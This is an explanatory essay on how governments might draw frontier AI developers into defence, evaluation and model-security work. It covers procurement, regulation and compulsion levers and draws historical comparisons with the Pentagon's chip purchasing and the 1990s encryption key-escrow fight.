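# Whether governments can attract frontier AI developers to security work as commercial markets dominate

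## What governments want from AI developers, and what they can offer or threaten

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Governments want these developers to build products for defence and intelligence agencies, give officials access to test their models, and protect their models and other systems against theft and misuse. It is uncertain how much of this security work governments can obtain, because the developers raise their capital from private investors and earn most of their revenue from commercial customers.

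*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts that European academics had the first ideas about nuclear technology, the US government then built the wartime weapons programme, and private firms entered civilian nuclear power only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In AI, by contrast, private firms lead while they are still discovering what the models can do and what dangers they carry. Government is one of four markets open to them, along with enterprises, consumers and the developer's own internal use, such as writing code for its next model. People in the industry generally expect enterprises to become the largest source of revenue. A defence ministry is therefore asking for engineers and computing power that the firm could use to serve bigger customers.

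### Three kinds of security work

A firm may agree to one kind of security work and refuse another, because each requires it to give up something different. Supplying defence customers means giving up some control over how they use the product. OpenAI accepted this in February 2026, when it reached an agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), the disclosed terms leave the Pentagon to interpret which uses are lawful. Yet OpenAI has also published the weights of some of its models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Protecting a model depends on controlling copies of its weights, and OpenAI gave up that control for the models whose weights it published.

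Evaluation access means that outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, preferably before release. It takes up the firm's time and exposes some of its secrets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions to the US government in which Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies learn to assess any powerful AI system rapidly. Anthropic also agreed to outside scrutiny after refusing a government buyer's terms. In early 2026 it rejected the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of its models because it would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and six technology companies. The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration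 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the company is a weaker check than a government tester.

Developers can lose sales when they restrict a model for security reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access only to approved users, who were to use it to strengthen cyber defences. At the time, Anthropic was still in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

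### Four levers

A government can change what a firm gains or loses by cooperating, most simply by buying from it. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes how its contract requirements can spread beyond military systems and become de facto rules. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, this happens partly because private companies can copy the government's purchasing standards, and a developer can use the government's trust to win over cautious enterprise customers. But a contract binds only the parties who signed it, as Tillipman points out, so a developer that never bids can ignore the terms.

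A legal duty reaches the developer whether or not it sells anything to the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the duties that a government might impose under four headings:

- notice before a frontier training run
- information about physical security and cybersecurity
- reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs
- the results of safety tests

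The same paper suggests drawing firms into such a scheme by making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part.

Law also affects how developers compete. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails account for 5 to 16 per cent of the computing cost of running leading models. A developer that bears this cost alone gives its competitors a price advantage, but requiring guardrails from every developer removes most of that advantage. However, Gertz and Kilcrease expect rule-making to lag behind the technology, so rigid rules could block useful work and miss new dangers.

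The third lever is access to things the state controls, including permits, public land, export licences and secrets. Developers ask for some of these unprompted. Anthropic pressed the US government on energy and barriers to deployment, and both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted classified intelligence about threats. A classified briefing requires little from the state, and no commercial supplier can offer one. Gertz and Kilcrease propose that the United States attach conditions to foreign purchases of its AI infrastructure, including security standards for data centres and checks on who the customers are.

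The last lever is compulsion, meaning orders and penalties aimed at particular firms. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president require firms to fill government orders before others and to provide information. Compulsion can work very fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a 2026 export-control directive that took effect within days. Enterprises that used the affected models through cloud platforms lost access at once, because the directive bound the models' supplier and the platforms could not keep offering them.

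The Pentagon also used compulsion against Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that Congress did not intend such powers to be used to force a company to accept contract terms it has rejected. It predicts that the harm will reach well beyond one lost contract as other agencies drop the supplier. In late March 2026, a federal district court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026).

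Voluntary promises are harder to classify. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the Accord as self-regulation. No purchase or statute backed it. A firm might sign such a promise for goodwill or in the hope of putting off a stricter law. In the second case, the possibility of a law has some effect on the firm before any legislature passes one.

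### Share of sales, monopsony and the outside option

The government share of sales is the fraction of a firm's or industry's total sales that the government buys. A long-standing theory in the study of organisations holds that firms with a higher share are more likely to do what the government wants. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. Managers were willing to give up more where the state bought a larger proportion of the firm's output. Among American defence contractors, they found that firms more dependent on government gave more positive replies to women who enquired about jobs, at a time when affirmative action law covered such hiring. Both findings are correlations, and firms already inclined to please the state may have sought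 more of its business. The positive replies also don't show that the contractors hired more women.

At the far end of the scale lies monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. American aerospace was close to it for decades. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Monopsony* (1973) complained that the federal government, as sole buyer of so much specialised equipment, had wide powers to dictate how companies bid for, designed and delivered it. The association spoke for the sellers, who had reason to stress the buyer's power, but economists of defence still use the concept. Driessnack, in a 2025 paper on defence acquisition, models the Defense Department as a monopsony firm and considers the comparison with commercial markets misleading. For a missile it is misleading. A general-purpose AI model has many buyers, and there the state comes near to monopsony only for special versions, such as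 those built for classified networks. (The microchip industry passed from one condition to the other, as the next section relates.)

An outside option is what a party can get if it walks away from a deal. Its effect on bargaining is easy to overstate. Suppose a firm and a ministry can create a gain of $100 million by working together, and with no alternatives they would split it equally. The firm then receives another offer worth $30 million, which it can take only if it drops the ministry. One conventional method gives the firm $65 million, which is its $30 million plus half of the remaining $70 million. A strategic analysis gives it only $50 million, because the firm would not give up $50 million to take $30 million, and the ministry can therefore ignore the threat. If the other offer is worth $80 million, the ministry must match it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton,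 1989) tested both approaches, and the strategic prediction that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would really take it performed well.

Large commercial revenue strengthens an AI developer's bargaining position with the Pentagon only when commercial and Pentagon work conflict. They conflict when the government's terms would drive away other customers and staff, or when the developer lacks the chips and engineers to serve everyone. Often the developer can serve both, and then commercial revenue gives it no extra leverage.

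Governments can also turn to other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. But replacing a supplier takes time. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that American commanders depended so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that, if the company tried to withdraw it, the administration would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

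### A condition for cooperation

These considerations fit into a single comparison. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and no established result, though economists use a similar idea, the participation constraint, when they ask whether someone is at least as well off inside an arrangement as outside it. A firm cooperates when

**contract profit + side benefits + penalties avoided > compliance costs + losses among other customers and staff.**

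Government purchases raise the first term. Offering access raises the second, and threatening to take away something the firm already has raises the third. Legal duties and compulsion mainly affect the third term. A duty that binds every developer also reduces the losses on the right-hand side, because customers can't switch to a less restricted rival.

In an example with invented figures, a firm has annual sales of $10 billion and a profit margin of 10 per cent. If it complies with a request from the state, it loses 2 per cent of its other business. If it refuses, it loses all its government sales and cannot replace them. The state accounts for half of the firm's total sales in one version of the example and 0.5 per cent in the other.

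| Millions of dollars a year | State is 50% of sales | State is 0.5% of sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract profit | 500 | 5 |
| Side benefits | 20 | 20 |
| Penalties avoided | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance costs | −40 | −40 |
| Profit lost with other customers | −10 | −20 |
| Cost of replacing staff who leave | −10 | −10 |
| **Net gain from cooperating** | **460** | **−45** |

If the state accounts for 50 per cent of the firm's sales, officials could add demands costing almost $460 million a year before the firm would do better to refuse. If the state accounts for 0.5 per cent, the firm declines. To change that decision through purchases alone, the government would have to pay more than $95 million for work now priced at $50 million. A rich state can find the money, but its officials would have to justify paying nearly double. A threat could also change the decision. A one-in-ten chance of losing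 $500 million has an expected cost of $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the firm's sales, which is enough to make the firm accept.

Compliance costs stay at $40 million in both columns because much of the compliance work is the same whatever the order's size. *Military Acquisitions*, a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gathered the views of 12 innovative companies that did not typically sell to the Pentagon. Their representatives cited a complex process, long contracting timelines, an unstable budget, special contract terms, intellectual property concerns and inexperienced contracting staff. The sample is too small to show how common each obstacle is, but most would hinder a small contract about as much as a large one. The Pentagon can avoid some of them with an other transaction agreement, a contract form exempt from many federal purchasing rules,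 but the parties must then negotiate protections that ordinary contracts include by default, such as the procedure for disputes.

The losses on the right-hand side are the hardest to forecast, and a refusal can even attract customers. After OpenAI made its Pentagon deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped lift Claude to first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI amended its terms within days. The sum also leaves out conviction, since a founder may refuse a use at any price. Pfeffer and Salancik treat organisations as coalitions of interests. This description fits these companies well because the people who sign a contract may want something different from the researchers who build the model.

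### Why a small customer can still have influence

Share of sales measures only part of dependence. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, begin with the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 rule that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Pfeffer and Salancik later broke dependence down into the importance of a resource, its holder's discretion over it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance has two parts, magnitude and criticality. Magnitude is the proportion of a firm's inputs or sales that the resource accounts for, and criticality is whether the firm could keep going without it. Electricity may be a small item in a company's budget and still be critical. But an electric company cannot simply refuse to sell, so it has little discretion and gains little power from electricity's importance.

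Government contracts may bring a frontier developer little revenue, and it may be able to operate without them. But it cannot grow without data centre permits, grid connections and export licences, even though these may bring in no revenue directly. Officials often have discretion over such approvals, and a firm that wants to build in a given country cannot get them from anyone else. Governments also write the laws that govern a developer's sales to other customers, even when they buy only half of one per cent of its output themselves.

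This influence has limits. Courts can suspend a penalty, and a state that cripples a supplier loses what it was buying. Gertz and Kilcrease also warn that a single company with a monopoly on powerful AI could become too big to fail and resist constraints it dislikes, whereas officials may find it easier to coordinate a handful of competitors through voluntary commitments.

Most governments also lack the strongest of these means. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, and that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. Nearly all other states reach frontier models through cloud services and programming interfaces. They can pass laws and buy AI services, but a foreign government can order their access cut off and ask for security commitments or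 limits on cooperation with China before restoring it. While a state is cut off, attackers still have capabilities close to the frontier.

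## How the Pentagon went from main to minor customer for microchips, 1958–2025

The American microchip industry is the standard example of a government losing its power as a buyer. A microchip, or integrated circuit, puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. US government agencies bought practically every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962, but only about a tenth of them by 1978. The Pentagon has since tried research contracts, subsidies, looser specifications, a reserved production line and part-ownership of a manufacturer to get the chips it needs from firms that sell mainly to other customers.

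### From sole customer to a tenth of the market

Most accounts of the decline go back to a 1971 study by the economist John Tilton, whose figures Richard Levin reprinted in 1982. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, reproduces Tilton's series for integrated circuits and a longer one for all semiconductors, including single transistors. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery 2011) gives another estimate for integrated circuits that runs to 1978. The table shows all three series alongside some prices from the period.

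| Year | Integrated circuits sold ($ million) | Government share, Tilton (%) | Government share, Mowery (%) | Government share of all semiconductors (%) | Price quoted for an integrated circuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 39 | over $100 for many types |
| 1963 | 16 | 94 | – | 35 | – |
| 1964 | 41 | 85 | – | 28 | about $3 for a simple logic gate, in bulk |
| 1965 | 79 | 72 | 55 | 28 | $1 for an industrial flip-flop |
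| 1966 | 148 | 53 | – | 27 | – |
| 1967 | 228 | 43 | – | 27 | – |
| 1968 | 312 | 37 | – | 25 | – |
| 1969 | 413 | – | 36 | 17 | – |
| 1974 | 1,204 | – | 20 | 9 | – |
| 1978 | 2,080 | – | 10 | 12 (1977) | – |

The prices are quotes for particular parts, not averages, so they show only how steep the fall was. Tilton estimated the shares for 1962 to 1964 himself. The two series for integrated circuits differ by 17 percentage points in 1965 but are nearly equal at the end of the decade. Both include purchases for NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon.

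The government's share of the overall semiconductor market peaked at 48 per cent in 1960. It dominated only the market for the newest device, the integrated circuit, and only for a few years. Its purchases of integrated circuits doubled from $57 million in 1965 to $115 million in 1968, but its share of sales halved because other customers' purchases grew much faster.

Even the later shares may overstate the government's importance as a customer, since sales figures often leave out the chips firms make for their own use. According to Levin, IBM alone made nearly 15 per cent of American integrated circuits and put them in its own computers. One estimate that Slomovic cites puts the military share of semiconductor sales at 7 per cent by the mid-1980s.

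### How Apollo and Minuteman II paid for early production

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew that the armed services wanted smaller electronics. Each service was funding its own approach to miniaturisation. The Army, for example, spent $26 million on Micromodule between 1957 and 1963. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, but the Air Force soon gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop Kilby's device. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, filed a patent for a version that could be mass-produced.

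Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, then the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced it would use them in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force then chose them for guidance in its Minuteman II missile. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002) reports that almost all the integrated circuits made in the United States in the early 1960s went into these two programmes. Both customers cared more about reliability than weight, though weight mattered too. By mid-1964 the circuits in the Apollo computer had run for a combined 19 million hours with two failures, one of which happened when someone moved the computer.

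The high prices the government paid for the first units justified the investment in a production line, and its progress payments before delivery reduced the firms' risk. The volume of orders also brought costs down. Tilton found that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of producing early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in output, reduce the cost to between 3 and 11 per cent of its original level.

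Fairchild cut its prices sharply to create a civilian market before costs had fallen that far. According to *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001), the company lowered them until an integrated circuit cost less than the separate components and the labour of connecting them. In May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) described Fairchild's low-priced "industrial" circuits, which matched the military ones except that they worked over a narrower temperature range. By late 1965 some circuits for industry cost a dollar, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). Noyce underestimated how fast civilian demand would grow. In 1964 he thought military and space uses might still take 55 per cent of integrated circuits in 1970, but by Tilton's count the government's share was already down to 37 per cent in 1968.

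While it had the buying power, the military required each supplier to set up a "second source", another American firm that could make an identical part in case the first ran into trouble or left the business. To comply, competitors had to exchange designs and explain their manufacturing processes to each other. The military also bought from firms with little or no record as defence suppliers, which European defence ministries seldom did. In 1959 new firms received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. Mowery argues that these policies helped to produce an unusually open and competitive industry. The same firms then built the commercial market that made the Pentagon a minor customer.

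It is harder to say what would have happened without the military. Slomovic notes that defence-funded research produced almost none of the industry's major inventions, and that telephone companies and computer makers would eventually have needed something like the integrated circuit anyway. If so, government orders brought the industry forward by a few years. But she points out that new capabilities led to new uses, which paid for further capabilities, so nobody can cleanly separate the military's contribution from the market's.

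### Why Fairchild sold to the military but avoided its research money

Fairchild depended on military orders in its early years, and profits from the Minuteman programme helped pay for the manufacturing process behind Noyce's circuit. But Noyce claimed that military research contracts never supplied more than 4 per cent of Fairchild's research and development budget. His colleague Gordon Moore estimated at the time that government contracts took up about 5 per cent of the laboratory's effort in 1962.

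Noyce's reasons were practical, unlike the refusals on principle that some technology firms made decades later. He thought that few research directors anywhere were fit to judge semiconductor work, and that career Army officers rarely were. Heinrich argues that ownership of inventions mattered at least as much. When the government paid for research, it could claim rights to the results, and in the 1960s NASA began licensing such inventions to other contractors. Fairchild kept its processes and designs to itself by funding its own research.

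Despite this distaste, Fairchild did some work for the government. Moore wrote that the contracts had given the laboratory "invaluable experience", and Harry Sello, another Fairchild veteran, recalled that the firm picked projects that would also advance its commercial products. It later accepted Pentagon money to develop chips that could survive the radiation from a nuclear explosion. The journal American Affairs reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also gave Fairchild substantial funding for low-power chips. Noyce's figure of 4 per cent may therefore understate the government's importance to particular lines of work.

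Noyce and Moore took the same attitude to Intel, which they founded in 1968. In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, a programmable computer on a single chip, which it had developed without military support for a Japanese calculator company. The armed services wanted microprocessors but got them late, partly because the military standards for them took so long to write. Intel released its 8086 processor in June 1978 and the military version two years later, when commercial customers already had the 8086's successor.

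Yet Intel did help the government when a request suited the company. In 1980 Moore gave Sandia National Laboratories, a federal weapons laboratory, a royalty-free licence to the design of an earlier processor, the 8080. Sandia developed a radiation-hardened version, and Intel gave the laboratory similar licences for almost every processor the company designed over the next two decades. Because Sandia did the specialised work, Intel's engineers could stay on commercial products.

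### VHSIC: paying for military chips directly

By the late 1970s military electronics lagged well behind the best commercial chips. Weapons also needed parts that tolerated extreme heat, cold and radiation, and that suppliers would keep making for as long as the weapons stayed in service. Few commercial customers wanted any of this. The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which it began to plan in 1979 and launched in 1980. It budgeted slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme ran for ten years and cost nearly $900 million.

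The first goal was to make chips five times better than the best in any laboratory at the time, and the second phase aimed to improve on those twentyfold. Nine contractors did preliminary studies. Six of them went on to design and make the first chips, and three reached the last phase, each with $60 million for three years' work. A first-rate memory-chip factory cost about $200 million in 1988, so each contract would have covered less than a third of one plant. The Pentagon preferred to give the leading role to makers of complete military systems, such as Honeywell and Westinghouse, because it believed they were more likely to use the chips. It encouraged them to partner with commercial chipmakers.

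Some of the strongest chipmakers stayed out of the programme, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which both gave the likely security restrictions as a reason. To stop the Soviet Union from copying the chips, the Pentagon could classify the technology, restrict its export under two separate sets of rules, and forbid contractors to publish their research. The restrictions also covered manufacturing methods, so a firm that learned a better way to make chips under the programme might be unable to use it in the products that earned most of its revenue.

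AMD's refusal doesn't fit the theory that firms with a larger government share of sales are more compliant. Heinrich reproduces figures for 1978 in which military and aerospace contractors bought 30 per cent of AMD's integrated circuits, the highest share of any leading firm listed. Texas Instruments, which sold them 11 per cent, joined the programme. Two firms can't refute a general tendency, but AMD evidently cared more about the risk to future commercial sales than about its existing military business. In 1991, when AMD was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits, a spokesperson also worried about publicity that would make it look like a big military contractor.

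The firms that did join soon clashed with the Pentagon over the technology they developed. They had invested about $300 million of their own money, probably in the hope of commercial profits. They wanted to sell the technology widely and keep it from their rivals, while the Pentagon wanted to restrict commercial sales and spread it among defence suppliers. IBM got round this by combining its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the Pentagon could not force it to share.

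Judgements of the programme differ because developing the chips and getting the military to use them were separate matters. Slomovic reports that the first phase met its technical goals, though most contractors ran some months late. Mowery concludes that the programme as a whole failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government had left. The military's slow adoption of the chips supports Mowery's conclusion. By the spring of 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Managers of weapons programmes were reluctant to risk untried parts, and the new chips still cost more than the old ones.

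Commercial firms were meanwhile approaching similar performance at their own expense. General Electric's privately funded programme ran only about a year behind the VHSIC schedule, and Intel was preparing a processor with more than a million transistors. The Pentagon may have gained a few years' lead over the Soviet Union, as Slomovic suggests, but the slow uptake must have shortened that lead.

Defence money achieved more when it reached researchers before they had a product to protect. From 1977 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid universities to study chip design and computer architecture because it wanted faster processing for uses such as target recognition. One of its grants supported the Stanford student Andreas Bechtolsheim while he designed a workstation, and in 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems to sell it.

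### The 1987 warning and SEMATECH

During the 1980s the Pentagon's worry shifted from getting special chips to whether American chipmakers would survive. In 1975 American firms made 90 per cent of the world's dynamic memory chips, the industry's highest-volume product. By 1986 Japanese competition had driven all but two of the large American producers out of that market, and the American share had dropped to about 5 per cent.

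In 1962, defence and space orders were the whole market for integrated circuits. By 1987, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, was calling for immediate action by government, industry and universities to keep a domestic semiconductor production base and the expertise behind it. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the board presented semiconductor manufacturing as a matter of national security. Supporters of a subsidy argued that defence orders alone could no longer sustain the industry, so the Pentagon would have to pay for research that also served civilian products.

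The result was SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 companies formed in 1987. Together they had more than 80 per cent of American chipmaking capacity. The federal government provided about $100 million a year, initially half of the budget. Most of this money came through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The consortium aimed to improve manufacturing in general, not to produce a military chip. In 1988 it appointed Noyce, who had kept Fairchild's laboratory away from military money, as its head. The search had lasted more than a year, according to Physics Today's *Bob Noyce Created Silicon Valley and Now He's Asked to Save It*.

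Intel and AMD, which had stayed out of VHSIC, joined SEMATECH. It offered help with a problem they already had, and its members could use the results in their main business. Foreign firms could buy the results after two years. Some officials feared the processes and designs would not meet military specifications, and people in the industry feared the government would try to direct the research.

The members would not share their most valuable manufacturing methods with direct competitors, so the consortium turned to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. That arrangement lasted longer, although some important American equipment makers still failed and members did not always buy the machines they had helped develop. Federal funding had ended by 1997.

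American market shares recovered in the early 1990s, but Mowery attributes much of the improvement to the troubles of Japanese manufacturers and to new chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, which bought American equipment. The best evidence for SEMATECH's value is that its members kept paying for it after the subsidy stopped. The Pentagon got some help preserving a domestic industry, which the Defense Science Board had asked for, but no promise that chipmakers would make the parts it wanted.

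### Commercial parts, and the chipmakers' departure

William Perry was a pioneer of Silicon Valley's defence industry before he became a senior Pentagon official in the Carter administration, where he argued that American forces needed much better weapons because the Soviet Union's forces outnumbered them. In June 1994, as defence secretary, he reversed the usual way of buying. He signed a memorandum directing the armed services to describe the performance they needed and to rely on commercial standards where they could. Detailed military specifications became a last resort that required a waiver. The policy, which officials call commercial off-the-shelf buying, had no large budget and was meant to save money and give the military newer technology.

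The case for merging civilian and military production was strong for chips. The delay to Intel's 8086 had shown the drawbacks of separate military standards, and commercial suppliers had already saved the Pentagon billions of dollars in development costs. Some commercial parts had also become tougher, and advocates pointed out that chips mounted on car engines could already withstand conditions described in military specifications.

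The policy brought newer parts into weapons but did nothing to make chipmakers keep producing old ones. A fighter aircraft may stay in service for decades, while a commercial chip may be on sale for only a few years. Intel and Motorola closed their military product lines during the 1990s, as defence budgets shrank and commercial demand boomed. They would probably have left even without the memorandum, since the military's share of sales was already below 10 per cent. After they left, the Pentagon had to stockpile discontinued parts, redesign equipment around new ones, or buy from small specialist firms that took over old designs.

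### A reserved production line and a stake in Intel

Some chips are too sensitive to buy on the open market because a hostile manufacturer could copy a secret design or add a hidden fault. The Pentagon and the NSA had made some of their own chips, but keeping a government factory up to date became too expensive. In 2004 they turned to IBM under an arrangement called Trusted Foundry. For about $600 million over ten years, IBM made small batches of chips for them at secure American plants, using much the same technology as for its commercial customers.

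The arrangement gave the government about a decade of access to advanced manufacturing at a fraction of the cost of building a factory, but no say in whether IBM stayed in the business. IBM's chip division was losing money, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, a manufacturer owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, $1.5 billion to take the division over. The government's roughly $60 million a year was too little to offset a loss on that scale. GlobalFoundries continued the secure work after the sale closed in 2015. Three years later it stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips, so the Pentagon's trusted supplier was no longer at the leading edge.

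Intel was the obvious American alternative, but it was in trouble. By April 2024 outside manufacturers made roughly 30 per cent of the silicon in its chips, according to American Affairs, and it relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC for its most complex products. In September 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to build protected capacity for advanced military chips in the United States. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises domestic chipmaking, and the maximum award was five times what the Pentagon had agreed to pay IBM over ten years.

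In August 2025 the Trump administration went further and took 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion. It used money that had already been appropriated, with $5.7 billion coming from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. Intel still had to deliver the secure chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a right to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority control of its manufacturing business, the kind of exit that had ended the arrangement with IBM.

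The government's stake in Intel may help keep a leading American chip manufacturer in business, but it does not make the government a large customer. Intel still needs commercial orders to fill its factories.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI differs from microchips in who the first customers were. Government agencies were the first to buy integrated circuits, and they paid for the early production that made them cheap. Developers of large language models were selling to consumers and businesses before defence ministries placed any large orders. Defence research helped create the computers, networks and university departments on which AI depends, but it didn't make the Pentagon a major early customer of today's developers, so the Pentagon had much less buying power to lose than it did with chipmakers.

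A government's influence as a customer depends on when it buys as well as on its share of sales. When IBM was deciding in the 1950s whether to put its 650 computer into full production, it forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. The expected federal sales influenced its decision to go ahead, and it eventually sold 1,800 machines. A fifth of expected sales could matter so much because IBM had not yet committed to production. A frontier AI developer with a large commercial business has already made a similar commitment, so the same share of its sales would probably give the government less influence.

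The second-source rule would also be hard to repeat. It protected the military from depending on one supplier by making competitors share chip designs. That dependence has returned with commanders' reliance on Claude. The closest equivalent for AI would be for a developer to hand its model weights to a rival, but then the weights could be stolen from more places. Buying different models from several developers avoids that risk, but the models are not interchangeable as second-sourced chips were.

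The chip industry after about 1978 is a closer match for frontier AI, because by then the Pentagon was a small customer asking for special treatment. Within a decade, Intel refused to join VHSIC, licensed its processor designs to Sandia for free and joined SEMATECH, while the military's share of the market changed little. Joining VHSIC risked restrictions on Intel's commercial technology, whereas the Sandia licence did not affect its business and SEMATECH was designed to help it. Potential losses among other customers therefore explain Intel's choices better than contract profit does.

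AI developers have one advantage over the chipmakers in serving such a customer, because supplying a model for a classified network takes secure computers and specialised staff but no separate production line. However, AI developers now have to argue about what the military does with their products, which the chipmakers seldom did. The Intel stake is an even less certain precedent, because Intel accepted the government as a shareholder when it was short of money and orders. A developer that can raise billions from private investors has less reason to agree.

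## Firms that refused the state over encryption, phones and drones, 1993–2018

Intel and AMD stayed out of the VHSIC programme because its restrictions might have reduced their commercial sales. Between 1993 and 2018, other technology firms resisted the American government for similar reasons, but in public. Computer companies feared that foreigners would stop buying their products if the government held the encryption keys. Apple refused to weaken the security of its phones, and Google gave up a drone contract after its staff protested.

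### How the Clipper chip worked

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, governments were almost the only ones with strong encryption. By the early 1990s companies wanted it for their networks and email, and the FBI feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to encrypt telephone calls strongly while still allowing the police to decrypt them.

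Police access relied on key escrow, which means depositing a copy of a key with a third party. Each chip had its own permanent key, split between two government agencies, so neither could unlock a call alone. For every call, the chip also transmitted a short block of data containing that call's temporary key, locked with the permanent one. Police with a court order could record the call, identify the chip, collect both parts of its permanent key and unlock the conversation.

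The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) argued that the scheme gave the police no new powers, since they would still need legal authority for each wiretap. It also said that the public would get better encryption than many commercial products offered, without giving terrorists and drug dealers a safe channel. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code to which the government held the keys. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, later offered a partial answer. He said the agency expected criminals to write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit, and worried more about well-made products from large companies.

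Firms did not have to adopt the Clipper chip, so the government tried to make it the standard by buying it. The attorney general planned to buy several thousand devices, and in February 1994 the administration adopted the technology as a federal standard. After government lobbying, AT&T scrapped its original design for a secure telephone and released a version with the chip, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

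Export rules gave the government a second way to press firms. American law classed encryption products as munitions, and officials usually refused to let firms export those with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for the NSA to try them all. In February 1994 the White House promised to let firms export strong encryption to most countries if it used the escrow chip, which allowed the government to unlock it.

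The chip had little support outside government. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written from the pro-encryption side, reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. Twenty-six large computer companies, including AT&T, questioned whether the plan made economic sense, and activists planned to boycott AT&T for adopting the chip. The chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's laboratories, showed that users could disable police access and still have the strong encryption.

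### Why key escrow failed, and the end of export controls

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to Clipper, but the administration kept pursuing key escrow in other forms until 1997. It proposed that private companies hold the keys, and in October 1996 it offered to let firms export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to build a system for recovering keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Export licences lasted six months, and a firm that made no progress on its recovery system could lose its licence.

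The offer seemed to work at first. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, which grew to more than fifty members. Within a year, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, was attacking the idea in the *New York Times*. He later recalled that some members wanted to help while others just didn't want to say no. The government obtained promises in return for export licences, but no key-recovery system came into general use.

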